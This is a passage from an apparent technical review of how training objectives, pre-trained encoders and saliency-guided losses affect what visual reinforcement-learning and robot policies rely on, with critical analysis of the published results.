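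In training, the method finds moments when one component's previous value and the action were similar, and swaps the other components between them. A discriminator learns to tell the real combinations from the swapped ones, and the encoder learns to make them indistinguishable. A version that didn't condition on the previous value and action did worse in training and after the researchers reversed the colours.

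Dunion and colleagues added CMID to SVEA, a reinforcement-learning method that already uses augmentation, and compared the result with SVEA alone and three other methods. When the colours changed after training, CMID raised SVEA's returns by 77% on average before any further learning. The other methods all lost performance under the change, except where they had failed to learn the task. One of them, CURL, adds a contrastive loss, and its result fits the prediction for contrastive objectives, because colour helps to match two views of a frame unless the augmentation changes the colour.

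The researchers also tested the pole-balancing agents on 216 colours, spaced evenly over the range of possible colours, with five seeds.

| Return on the pole task | SVEA | SVEA with CMID |
|---|---|---|
| Worst colour | 166 | 379 |
| Average | 220 | 692 |
| Best colour | 589 | 834 |

The gap in the average is about 2.8 times its standard error if the published margins are standard errors, and larger if they are standard deviations. This is good evidence that the auxiliary loss made the agents less dependent on colour, because only the colour changed, not the bodies or the task. Agents trained with CMID still depended on colour to some extent, as the gap between their best and worst colours shows.

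The encoder's saliency maps add a possible explanation, because they show that some of CMID's components responded specifically to the pole's length, the feature that distinguishes the two bodies. But the loss does not affect which components the policy uses, so the policy could still have relied on one that represented colour. Training somewhat discouraged this, since colour was misleading in one episode in twenty, and the returns on new colours suggest that the policy mostly did not rely on colour.

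CMID also improved returns on the training colours, so part of its advantage on new colours may come from greater skill rather than less reliance on colour. Comparing saved versions of the two agents that have equal training returns would separate these effects. The experiments changed only the robot's colour. Dunion and colleagues leave background videos and camera angles to future work, and expect that backgrounds that stay correlated over many time steps may require a loss that conditions on more of the past.

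## What comparisons of pre-trained encoders for robots have found

A game-playing agent can learn from millions of frames, but a robot may have only a few dozen demonstrations of its task. Roboticists therefore often take a large encoder that someone else trained on photographs or video, and use behaviour cloning to train a small policy on its output. Most freeze the encoder, though some fine-tune it. This makes it easy to compare many encoders on the same robot. But the people comparing them did not choose the training images, augmentations or networks, so encoders with different objectives usually differ in several other ways too.

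### Encoders that outline objects

Burns, Witzel and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes Pre-Trained Visual Representations Successful for Robust Manipulation?*, compared 15 encoders on ten simulated tasks, such as opening a microwave and hammering a nail. They froze each encoder and trained 60 policies on it, using three seeds and two camera angles per task and only ten demonstrations. They then tested each policy in ten scenes with different lighting, different textures, or one, three or nine extra household objects.

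Four of the encoders came from robot-control projects. Two of them, R3M and VIP, learned from first-person video. R3M learned to give similar representations to frames close in time, and VIP learned a value function. The other two were versions of MVP, which learned by masked autoencoding, largely from footage of people handling objects. R3M and VIP did very well in the original scenes but lost their lead when the scene changed, and the best of the four ranked only seventh of 15. The smaller MVP encoder's average success rate fell from 39.9% to 6.6%.

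Burns and colleagues then looked for a property of the encoder that would predict success in the altered scenes. They considered success in the original scenes, accuracy at classifying ImageNet photographs, and shape bias, which is how often a network classifies an object by its shape when shape and texture conflict. For the vision transformers, they also measured how well the encoder's attention outlined objects. A vision transformer usually has an extra vector, the CLS token, that summarises the whole image. They averaged this token's last-layer attention weights for each patch over heads, then scored the overlap with labelled objects using the Jaccard index (intersection over union).

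The Jaccard index had a strong positive correlation with success in altered scenes. For transformers, ImageNet accuracy predicted success poorly and shape bias had little correlation with it. Success in the original scenes was a better predictor, with exceptions such as the smaller MVP encoder. The encoders with the highest Jaccard index still had the highest success rates as the number of extra objects increased, even though an encoder that outlines objects might be expected to outline distractors too and so do badly.

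The comparison between these predictors was slightly uneven because the Jaccard correlation covers ten transformers, while ImageNet accuracy and shape bias were available for only seven. The three missing encoders all learned by masked autoencoding, and one of them is the encoder that fell to 6.6%. If all three combine poor outlines with poor robustness, they strengthen the Jaccard correlation but cannot affect the other two. Comparing all the predictors on the same seven encoders would be fairer. Ten encoders is also a small sample, and a rank correlation across ten has to exceed about 0.65 to be distinguishable from chance at the usual 5% level.

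Burns and colleagues measured the Jaccard index on PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, rather than on images of the robot's workspace. The index therefore describes the encoder's general behavior, and doesn't show whether the encoder attended to the microwave handle or whether the policy relied on it.

### What else differed between the encoders

The training objective could well be responsible for the outlines. In *Teaching Matters*, Walmer, Suri and colleagues (2023) found that vision transformers attend differently depending on the kind of supervision they were trained with, although some patterns, such as heads that attend to a neighbouring patch, appear in all of them. But the encoders that Burns and colleagues tested also differed in other ways that could affect robustness directly, as these six show.

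| Encoder | Objective | Training images | Parameters | Augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, small | Classification | 1.2 million (ImageNet) | 22 million | Crops, flips |
| MAE, small | Masked autoencoding | 1.2 million (ImageNet) | 22 million | Resizing, crops |
| DINO, small | Self-distillation | 1.2 million (ImageNet) | 22 million | Crops, colour changes, blur |
| MoCo-v3, small | Contrastive | 1.2 million (ImageNet) | 22 million | Colour changes, flips, blur |
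| MoCo-v3, base | Contrastive | 1.2 million (ImageNet) | 88 million | Colour changes, flips, blur |
| MVP, base | Masked autoencoding | 4.5 million (mostly video) | 88 million | None |

In self-distillation, a network learns to match the output of a slowly updated copy of itself on a different view of the same image. Comparing DINO with the small MoCo-v3 comes closest to isolating the effect of the objective. Comparing either with the MAE encoder changes the augmentation as well as the objective, and training on recoloured images could by itself help with a change of lighting.

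Burns and colleagues conclude that augmentation mattered more than whether training used labels. A supervised transformer trained on images with altered textures also did well in the altered scenes. But strong augmentation was not enough by itself. DINOv2 was also trained with it, on 142 million images, yet the small version they tested did worse than its predecessor, DINO. The network architecture also mattered with DINO training, where a transformer was much more robust than a ResNet, but with MoCo-v3 the two were about equal.

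The researchers also compared the last two encoders in the table, MoCo-v3 and MVP, on a real two-armed robot. Each encoder provided the starting weights for a policy that learned from 50 demonstrations to pick up a screwdriver. In the test, the screwdriver was in a new position and the light came from another direction. The policy that started from MoCo-v3 succeeded in four of ten attempts, and the one that started from MVP succeeded in none.

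Ten attempts per policy provide little evidence about which is better. The 95% confidence interval is 12% to 74% for four successes in ten and 0% to 31% for none in ten, so the true success rates could be equal. If the two policies were equally good and four of the 20 attempts succeeded, all four would belong to the same policy about 9% of the time. The failures are more informative. The MVP policy failed to locate the screwdriver, while the MoCo-v3 policy located it reliably but often gripped it in the wrong place. This is consistent with the idea that outlining objects helps, but a difference in augmentation would explain it equally well.

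### Same encoder, different pooling

In *When Pre-trained Visual Representations Fall Short*, Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2025) tested whether the regions a policy relies on depend on how it reads a frozen encoder, and not only on the encoder's training objective. They used 14 encoders and ten simulated tasks. They argue that policies trained on one summary vector per image overfit to irrelevant parts of the scene, such as the texture of the tabletop. To address this, they add a small attention layer between the encoder and the policy that pools the encoder's local features with a learned query. They train only this layer and the policy on the demonstrations.

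With a transformer encoder, the layer can give a patch of tabletop almost no weight. On some tasks, adding the layer tripled the success rate under new lighting and tabletop textures. In the original scenes, the average success rate rose only from 63.1% to 66.4%. A deeper policy with as many parameters did not do as well, so the gain did not come just from training more parameters. Since the encoder was the same, its local features must already have contained what the policy needed in the altered scenes, and the less robust policies relied on the wrong ones.

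The encoders that gained most had learned at least partly by masked image modelling, which includes masked autoencoding. CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, and a transformer trained to classify images did not gain. Tsagkas and colleagues point out that CLIP and the classifier learn from the whole frame, while masked objectives supervise individual patches. A masked loss does little to make the encoder collect the important content in its summary vector, the CLS token. MVP's poor outlines may therefore reflect a weakness of its summary vector rather than a lack of information about objects.

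The same study found that the encoders gave nearly identical representations to frames of a gripper descending to a cube and frames of it lifting the cube. These frames differ mainly in the cube's height, which affects very few pixels, but they require opposite actions. Saliency maps would miss this problem, because a map could highlight the gripper and the cube perfectly even though the policy could not distinguish when to move down from when to move up. Adding elapsed time to the policy's input improved success, but that information isn't in the image, so a comparison of image reliance should provide it to every agent or to none.

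A follow-up paper, *Attentive Feature Aggregation* (Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues, 2025), measured attention on images from the robot's own demonstrations. It used a segmentation model to mark the robot arm and the objects the arm handled, then calculated the share of attention inside these masks. This share had a correlation of 0.81 with success in altered scenes. The entropy of the attention, which is higher when attention is more spread out, had a correlation of −0.87 with success.

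This result comes closest to confirming that of Burns and colleagues, and the masks make it more relevant to the task. However, the plots combine seven transformers, each with and without the learned pooling, for a total of 14 points, and the pooling generally raised both focus and success. If every encoder with the pooling had ranked above every encoder without it on both measures, the rank correlation would have averaged about 0.75 even with no relationship within either group. So if the published correlations cover all 14 points, they are weaker evidence about differences between encoders than they appear to be.

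The robot experiments provide more direct evidence because they changed the scene. A robot arm learned to put a small blue box in a can, using 60 demonstrations without distractors. The results below are from 20 attempts per condition, with half a point for picking up the box and half for placing it.

| Policy on DINOv3 features | Original scene | With distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Without learned pooling | 87.5% | 17.5% |
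| With learned pooling | 85.0% | 75.0% |

Attention spread over every recognisable object in the scene without the learned pooling, but was mostly on task-relevant regions with it. A saliency comparison of two training objectives could easily show a difference this large if one agent used a summary vector and the other a learned query.

### Scoring encoders without a policy

Robot trials are slow, so a way to judge an encoder from its representations alone would be useful. Yardi, Biruduganti and Ankile (2025) proposed two scores for this purpose in *Bridging the Sim2Real Gap*, which studies encoders for policies that are trained in simulation and then run on a real robot. They computed both scores for 23 encoders, using more than 50,000 simulated and real images of a robot arm building a small table.

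The action score is one minus the mean squared error of a linear probe that predicts the robot's action from the representation. The domain invariance score compares the average representation of the real images, $\mu_{\text{real}}$, with that of the simulated ones, $\mu_{\text{sim}}$:

$$\text{DIS} = 1 - \frac{\lVert \mu_{\text{real}} - \mu_{\text{sim}}\rVert_2}{\sqrt{d}},$$

where $d$ is the number of components, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Any negative result counts as zero.

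Encoders pre-trained on manipulation data had higher action scores. For example, R3M networks scored higher than ImageNet-trained ResNets of the same design. Yardi and colleagues also report that convolutional networks were more invariant than transformers. MCR, a convolutional network trained on robot data, was the best encoder overall, and DINOv2 was the worst. Grad-CAM maps seemed consistent with this ranking. MCR's maps focused sharply on the gripper and objects in both simulated and real images, while DINOv2's had no clear focus.

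The researchers computed maps for all 23 encoders but published only those for the best and worst, MCR and DINOv2. These two differ in objective, training data and architecture, and the paper does not specify which output the maps explain. Scoring all the maps against object masks would show whether focus on objects correlates with a high action score.

The scores themselves have weaknesses. If the actions have a variance of 0.05, a probe that always predicts the average action scores 0.95. Two sets of images can also have the same average representation without resembling each other. For example, if one component is 0.4 and 0.6 for two simulated images, and 0 and 1 for two real ones, both averages are 0.5 and the invariance score is a perfect 1. The paper is also inconsistent about whether a high or low invariance score is better. Its formula gives high scores to invariant encoders, but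 it treats the left side of its plot, where the score should be low, as the good side. The claim that convolutional networks are more invariant is hard to use until this is resolved.

This study is consistent with the finding by Burns and colleagues that pre-training on manipulation data did not necessarily make policies more robust, although Yardi and colleagues cite them as having found the opposite. A high action score mostly shows that the representation contains useful information under familiar conditions, and R3M did well in that respect in both studies. Yardi and colleagues trained no policies, so their results do not show how any of the encoders would perform on a robot after the scene changed.

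### An encoder trained on hand movements

Sharma, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Action-Image Pre-training for Visuomotor Control*, built the link to action into the objective. Their encoder, CAIP, learned from about 32,000 hours of first-person video of people using their hands, plus 88 hours of robot data. Each training example pairs an image and a written instruction with the movements of both hands over the next 64 frames, or about two seconds. If $u_i$ is the representation of image $i$ with its instruction, and $v_j$ is the representation of movement $j$, the loss for a batch of $K$ examples has the form

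$$L = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} \log \sigma\big(\ell_{ij}(t\,u_i\cdot v_j + b)\big),$$

where $\ell_{ij}$ is 1 for true pairs and −1 for mismatched ones, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $t$ and $b$ are learned numbers.

An encoder can lower this loss by keeping whatever helps predict the hand movement, which should include the posture of the hands and the object they are about to grasp. The background may also help when the batch contains many different scenes, because a sink, for example, makes some movements more likely than others.

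The published maps fit the first part of this prediction. CAIP attended to the hands and the object they were handling, whichever word of the instruction was used as the query. SigLIP, an encoder trained on images and captions, often attended to a few background patches. DINOv2's map separated the objects cleanly but did not highlight the relevant ones.

Sharma and colleagues made the maps for the three encoders in different ways. For SigLIP, they averaged the attention weights over heads. For DINOv2, they coloured the patches by the main directions of variation in their features, without using attention. For CAIP, they took the maximum attention weight over heads and words, then clipped the values at the 50th percentile, which blanks the lower half of them and makes any map look more focused. CAIP's attention weights also come from a pooling layer that the robot's policy does not use, since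 the policy receives the patch features directly.

The robot results are much stronger evidence that CAIP is useful. Sharma and colleagues froze nine encoders and trained the same type of policy on each, for a two-armed robot with five-fingered hands. CAIP averaged a 76% success rate over six tasks with 12 trials each. SigLIP 2 reached 43%, and SigLIP, DINOv2 and MVP all reached 42%. The encoder of the Qwen3.5 language model reached 34%, and the other three were between 17% and 27%. With 72 trials per encoder, a 33-point lead is too large to attribute to chance in the trials, though another training run might change it somewhat.

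Among the older encoders, results on a fruit-picking task suggest that the training objective affects success. Three encoders trained by masked autoencoding (MVP, VC-1 and VideoMAE) had success rates of 0% to 2%, while DINOv2, SigLIP and SigLIP 2 had rates of 38% to 52%. The masked encoders may have made it hard to tell kinds of objects apart. MVP reached 94% at dispensing soap, so the masked encoders did not fail at every task.

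Sharma and colleagues attribute CAIP's lead to its action-centred pre-training, because CAIP started from a smaller version of SigLIP 2 and beat a larger one. But that pre-training added both a new objective and 32,000 hours of relevant video. Continuing to train SigLIP 2 on the same video with its original image-and-text loss could separate their effects. On three simulated tasks, CAIP's success rate rose with the amount of video, from 50% of trials with a fifth of the data to 61% with half and 78% with all of it. SigLIP 2 succeeded in 72%, so CAIP was ahead only with the full dataset, by 28 successes to 26.

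The researchers also changed the lighting and added two distractors, a red book and a colourful toy tower, in three of the real-world tasks.

| Encoder | Original scene | Extra light | Dim light | Two distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAIP | 81% | 51% | 43% | 53% |
| MVP | 52% | 6% | 17% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5 | 36% | 22% | 24% | 28% |

CAIP had the highest success rate in every condition, but with two distractors its rate still fell by 28 points, or about a third. Qwen3.5's rate fell by only about a fifth. Focusing attention on the hands and the handled object evidently did not prevent other objects in view from disrupting the policy.

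MVP's collapse also suggests that masked encoders may need more than better pooling. The policy received all of MVP's patch features and could have ignored the patches showing the book and the tower, as the learned query of Tsagkas and colleagues apparently did with their distractors. It may not have done so because it was a large transformer trained on 200 demonstrations per task, none of which contained distractors, so its loss did not penalize responding to new objects. A single learned query has less freedom to respond to them. Training both kinds of policy on the same MVP features would test this explanation.

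## Objectives that train on saliency itself

The objectives compared so far influence reliance indirectly, by determining what the encoder keeps. A few methods influence it more directly, by including a saliency map in the training loss. Agents trained this way usually cope better with new backgrounds, and their maps look cleaner. However, the cleaner maps are weak evidence that reliance has changed, because the loss trains the network to produce them.

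### Learning from the agent's own map

Bertoin, Zouitine and colleagues introduced saliency-guided Q-networks (SGQN) in *Look where you look! Saliency-guided Q-networks for generalization in visual Reinforcement Learning* (2022). SGQN can extend any algorithm that learns Q-values. They built it on soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for continuous actions, with one encoder $f$ shared by the policy and the Q-function. SGQN adds four steps to training.

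1. Compute a gradient map of the Q-value, $\partial Q(s,a)/\partial s$, for image $s$ and action $a$. The experiments used guided backpropagation instead of the plain gradient.
2. Keep the top of the map. The mask $M$ is 1 for the highest-scoring inputs and 0 for the rest. Three stacked colour frames of 84 by 84 pixels contain 63,504 numbers, so keeping the top 5% leaves about 3,175.
3. Require a similar Q-value when the rest of the image is black. The consistency loss is
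$$L_C = \mathbb{E}\left[\big(Q(s,a) - Q(s\odot M,\,a)\big)^2\right],$$
and SGQN adds it, with a weight, to the usual loss for learning Q-values.
4. Train the features to predict the map. A small decoder $h$ receives the representation of an augmented image $\tau(s)$, which blends the original with a random photograph, and predicts the mask of the original:
$$L_{\text{map}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\text{BCE}\big(h(f(\tau(s)),a),\,M\big)\right],$$
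where BCE is binary cross-entropy, the standard loss for yes-or-no predictions.

Suppose the Q-value for "up" in the ball-and-paddle game is 0.9 on the full frame and 0.6 when the mask hides the texture. The consistency loss is then 0.3², or 0.09, and the network can lower it by making the Q-value depend less on the texture. The loss compares the outputs for two images rather than measuring the shape of the saliency map, so it does act on reliance, but only for one kind of change, turning the less salient pixels black.

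### Separating saliency from augmentation

Bertoin and colleagues trained agents on five simulated control tasks with a fixed background. They then tested the agents with natural video behind the robot ("video easy") and with the ground and shadows also replaced ("video hard"). The table gives average returns, out of a possible 1,000.

| Agent | Training scenes | Video easy | Video hard |
|---|---|---|---|
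| SAC | 543 | 321 | 126 |
| SAC with consistency loss | 781 | 647 | 362 |
| SAC with map prediction | 940 | 789 | 375 |
| SGQN (both) | 938 | 906 | 747 |

The most informative comparison is between the last two rows. The two agents differ only in the consistency loss and had almost the same return in the training scenes, but SGQN scored twice as high on video hard. Greater skill cannot explain that gap, so it is good evidence that the consistency loss reduced the agent's dependence on the scenery.

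The case for map prediction is weaker, because most of its gain may come from the photograph augmentation that was added to SAC with it. Together, the two changes raised the return in the training scenes by almost 400 points. SODA is a fairer control because it uses the same augmentation but trains the encoder to predict a representation of the original image instead of a saliency map. It scored 836 on video easy and 430 on video hard, slightly more than SAC with map prediction.

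Masking is a form of augmentation, so the consistency loss might help even with an arbitrary mask. Bertoin and colleagues note that SGQN resembles a combination of SODA and SVEA, which trains the Q-function on augmented images. When they combined the two directly, the return on video hard was 401, lower than for either method alone. This suggests that SGQN's gain doesn't come only from combining two augmentation losses. A closer control would keep a random 5% of the inputs instead of the most salient 5%.

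SGQN did not help in every new scene. On a task in which a robot arm reaches for a red disc, its average return in scenes with new colours and textures was 24.9, compared with −6.1 for SVEA. On a second task, putting a peg in a box, it had the best return in two of the three new scenes, but in the third it scored −72.0, below both SODA (16.9) and plain SAC (−59.6).

### Asking for the same focus and the same action

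SCPL, or salience-invariant consistent policy learning, is a 2025 method that applies the same idea to altered images. Its value-consistency loss uses saliency maps, cut off at a fixed quantile, to make the Q-function focus on the task-relevant regions of both the original image and an augmented copy. A second loss trains the encoder to represent the scene's dynamics. A third makes the policy choose similar actions for both images:

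$$L_\pi = L_{\text{SAC}} + \beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid f(s))\,\big\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid f(\tau(s)))\big)\right],$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two action distributions.

The SCPL paper justifies this third loss with a bound on how much return an agent can lose in new scenes. Let $\alpha$ be the largest change in the agent's action probabilities in any state, measured by the quantity $D$ from the intervention protocol, and let $\epsilon$ be the largest absolute advantage of any action. The stated bound is $2\epsilon\gamma\alpha^2/(1-\gamma)^2$, which fails when $\alpha$ is small. In one counterexample, a game has a single state, a good action earns 1, a bad one earns 0, and $\gamma = 0.99$. If an agent switches from always choosing the good action to choosing the bad one 0.1% of the time, its discounted return falls from 100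 to 99.9, a loss of 0.1, but the bound allows a loss of only 0.02. A bound of $2\epsilon\alpha/(1-\gamma)$ does hold, so the reasoning behind the third loss is still sound.

On video hard, SAC's average return was 145 in these experiments. Adding value consistency raised it to 733, adding policy consistency to 819, and the complete method reached 853, with three seeds per task. The first step again added augmentation along with saliency, so SVEA's 467 is a better baseline for it than SAC's 145. The published scores for SVEA and SGQN match those of Bertoin and colleagues almost exactly, so they probably come from that earlier work.

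SCPL's developers also scored saliency maps against masks of the task-relevant regions, averaging over the five video hard tasks.

| Agent | AUC | F1 | Return on video hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 0.811 | 0.341 | 145 |
| SVEA | 0.833 | 0.462 | 467 |
| SGQN | 0.862 | 0.463 | 747 |
| SCPL | 0.908 | 0.566 | 853 |

Reported accuracy also rose from 0.889 to 0.942, but accuracy is misleading when the masks are small. SCPL had the best score on every measure. SVEA and SGQN had nearly the same F1, although only SGQN trains on saliency and its return was 280 points higher. F1 rose by 0.121 from SAC to SVEA, which differ mainly in augmentation, and by less from SGQN to SCPL. A saliency map can therefore become cleaner without a saliency loss, and robustness can improve a lot with little change in F1.

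Further tests support SCPL more than they support saliency losses in general. On three robot-arm tasks with complex new table textures, SCPL averaged 65.1, SVEA 46.7 and SGQN 42.0, so SGQN no longer outperformed SVEA. In a driving simulator, agents trained in clear weather at noon were tested in rain and at sunset. Agents trained with SCPL drove 69% farther on average than those trained with SGQN, which drove 18% farther than those trained with SAC.

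### Maps without a reward, and maps from people

SGQN and SCPL need a reward, because the reward trains the Q-function that their maps explain. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, describe a way to obtain such maps before there is any reward. Their method, SRCP, uses successor features, which predict the discounted sum of future features under a given policy:

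$$\psi(s,a,z) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \varphi(s_{t+1})\right].$$

$\varphi$ is a list of learned features, and $z$ is a list of weights that defines a skill. If $\varphi$ held a robot's speed and height, $z = (1, 0)$ would describe a reward for speed alone. A skill's Q-value is the weighted sum $\psi(s,a,z)^\top z$, so SRCP can compute its gradient and keep the pixels with the largest gradients, as SGQN does.

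SRCP then trains the encoder to predict what happens next, both from the full image $o$ and from the masked image $o_\alpha$. With $o'$ as the next image, $g$ as a network that predicts its representation and $h$ as a network that predicts the action, the loss is

$$\begin{aligned} L = {} & \lVert g(f(o),a) - f(o')\rVert^2 + \lVert h(f(o),f(o')) - a\rVert^2 \\ & + \beta\Big(\lVert g(f(o_\alpha),a) - f(o')\rVert^2 + \lVert h(f(o_\alpha),f(o')) - a\rVert^2\Big). \end{aligned}$$

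Setting $\beta$ to zero gives the same agent without the saliency term. Sun and colleagues compared values of $\beta$ on four simulated walker tasks, using four seeds. The average return was 341 with $\beta = 0$, 373 with 0.2, 439 with 0.5 and 396 with 1. Removing the unmasked losses as well as the saliency term gave 345, so the whole benefit here seems to have come from the masked images. With a simulated cheetah, however, the complete method scored 602 and the version without any of these losses scored 600.

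We can't tell from these returns whether SRCP relies less on the background, because the tests changed the reward but not the scenery. In the example maps, earlier successor-feature agents respond to irrelevant regions, while SRCP responds to the robot's body. It is hard to know how typical those examples are without scores over many frames.

People can also supply the map. In *ViSaRL* (Liang, Thomason and Bıyık, 2024), an annotator clicks on the parts of a few images that seem relevant to the task, and a network learns to predict such maps for all the others. A transformer encoder then learns by masked autoencoding on pairs of images and maps. The loss adds the errors on the hidden patches of both:

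$$L = \sum_{i\in H_x}\ell(x_i,\hat x_i) + \sum_{j\in H_m}\ell(m_j,\hat m_j),$$

where $H_x$ and $H_m$ are the hidden patches of the image $x$ and the map $m$, hats mark the reconstructions, and $\ell$ is the reconstruction error. To redraw a hidden part of the map, the encoder has to recognise relevant objects in the visible parts of the image. This gives it a reason to keep small objects that ordinary masked autoencoding may neglect.

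Liang and colleagues froze the encoder and trained policies on four simulated manipulation tasks, with three seeds each. The average success rate was 48% after pre-training on images alone and 57% after pre-training on images and saliency maps. The policy received only the image in both cases, so the comparison isolates the effect of the objective unusually well. Most of the gain came from two tasks, opening a faucet and opening a door, where results varied widely between seeds. When the policy also received the predicted saliency map, the published average rose to 65%, but the published success rates for the four tasks average 71%. Pre-training with depth or surface orientation instead of saliency maps did no better than pre-training on images alone, so adding another kind of input was not enough by itself.

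Masking images with human saliency maps can hide things that the policy needs. When Liang and colleagues masked a convolutional agent's images this way, its success rate fell from 46% to 36%. Adding the map as an extra channel, which leaves the image intact, raised the rate to 58%. An agent that saw only the map succeeded 5% of the time, perhaps because the map does not show exactly how the gripper is oriented.

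ViSaRL also did well with new backgrounds. Over four control tasks with video overlays, it averaged 748, compared with 534 for the augmentation-based method RAD and 501 for the contrastive method CURL. The three agents differ in much more than the saliency term. On a real robot arm, ViSaRL's success rate was nearly twice that of a baseline without saliency.

### What a cleaner map is worth

*Learning to Explain* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes Concept-PPO, the clearest case of this circularity. Concept-PPO trains Atari agents both to earn reward and to reduce the discrepancy between their explanations and human annotations. In user studies, the explanations matched human judgement better than those of earlier methods. This result is useful if the aim is an explanation that people find natural, but it mainly shows that the training worked and is not evidence of what the policy relies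 on.

SGQN's loss is less circular because the consistency term compares Q-values rather than maps. But an agent can have a perfect map and a consistency loss of zero and still rely on the background. Suppose an agent in our game adds 0.3 to the Q-value for "up" whenever the background's average brightness exceeds 0.5, and every training texture has an average brightness near 0.2. Small changes in brightness don't affect the Q-value, so the gradient map is blank over the background. Blacking out the background doesn't affect the Q-value either, because it lowers the brightness to zero. Training gives the agent no particular reason to learn this rule, but neither of SGQN's saliency losses would remove it. Testing the agent on a background video with an average brightness of 0.8 would reveal it.

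SGQN's maps are harder to interpret because SGQN uses guided backpropagation to make them. Adebayo and colleagues found that guided-backpropagation maps of image classifiers hardly changed when they randomised the layers nearest the output. SGQN's maps differ from those of other agents, so they must depend partly on training, but a sharp outline of the robot could come largely from the method. The map that SGQN's decoder outputs is even less direct evidence of what the policy relies on, because it is only a prediction of a guided-backpropagation map. Bertoin and colleagues also chose the proportion of inputs to keep after a quick visual search, so the masks look sensible partly because the researchers selected them for that. The proportion affected performance as well, and keeping 5% instead of 2% on a pole-balancing task cut the return on video hard from 569 to 457.

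Bertoin and colleagues anticipated the circularity objection. They cite Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target, and they checked their agents with two attribution methods not used in training, occlusion and Guided Grad-CAM. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided-backpropagation map, so it is not fully independent of the training signal. For SGQN, both methods mostly highlighted the important objects, while the other agents still seemed to respond to the background. This partly answers the objection, but the evidence consists of example images from two tasks. Scoring the occlusion maps against masks for all five tasks would make it much stronger.

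The SCPL paper came closest to a direct intervention. It showed the robot in 20 poses, each against 40 video backgrounds, and plotted the agents' actions in two dimensions using t-SNE. SCPL's actions grouped by pose, whereas the other agents' actions for different poses overlapped. Only the background changed within each pose, so the grouping suggests that SCPL's policy responds mainly to the robot. The policy-consistency loss trained for this kind of stability, but on different altered images, so the test does not just repeat the training. Because t-SNE distorts distances, the average change in action per background swap would have been more useful than the plot.

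Returns in unseen scenes are the best evidence that these methods change reliance, because they are measured without a saliency map. SGQN, SCPL and ViSaRL all have such results, and SGQN also has the comparison at equal training return. SGQN's return still fell from 938 in the training scenes to 747 on video hard. Some of that drop may come from the policy still relying on distractors, and some from losing useful information, such as where the ground is.

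### When the early maps are wrong

At the start of training, the Q-function is untrained, so its saliency map may highlight the wrong pixels. The consistency loss could then train the agent to depend on those pixels, which would keep them highlighted in the next map. Bertoin and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes reasonably good initial maps, but argue that it can recover from poor ones because early maps are close to random. A random mask keeps pixels from across the whole image, and because neighbouring pixels carry similar information, the remaining pixels are enough to predict the Q-value. The ordinary Q-learning loss also still uses the full image. The maps should improve as the predictions do.

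Their results suggest that this usually works for robots that fill a good part of the frame, but it is less convincing for small objects. A random 5% of pixels would miss all 4 pixels of the ball in our game 81% of the time, since 0.95⁴ is about 0.81. Early maps may not be random, though. Guo and colleagues found that untrained networks already responded to conspicuous parts of the frame, which would help with a bright ball on a black background but not with a sharply patterned background. The benchmark trains agents on plain, fixed backgrounds, so it does not test patterned ones.

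The risk seems greater in SRCP because it has no reward to correct the maps. Sun and colleagues found that training an encoder on successor features alone tends to make it respond to irrelevant regions, yet SRCP derives its maps from successor features. Its main safeguard is to always train the encoder on the full image as well as the masked one. SRCP also recomputes the maps throughout training. Sun and colleagues attribute the lower return at $\beta = 1$ to excessive focus on the salient regions.

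An inaccurate saliency map can still mislead training when it is left out of the loss. *Enhancing Visual Domain Robustness in Behaviour Cloning via Saliency-Guided Augmentation* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a policy's saliency map only to decide how strongly to augment each pixel, with the strongest changes where saliency is low. This made policies more resistant to distractors and new backgrounds, in simulation and on real robots. But if an early map missed the ball, the method would augment the ball most strongly, making it a less reliable cue just when the policy needed to learn it.

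None of these safeguards would correct a map that highlights a misleading cue if the cue predicts reward accurately. In Pong, an early map might highlight the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. The paddle predicts future reward almost as well, so the Q-learning loss stays low. The consistency loss then trains the agent to give the same Q-values with the ball hidden, and map prediction trains the encoder to find the paddle. The agent would have a sharp map and a high return, and it would keep that return with a new background because the opponent would still be visible. We would have to hide the opponent, as Delfosse and colleagues did, to expose the problem.
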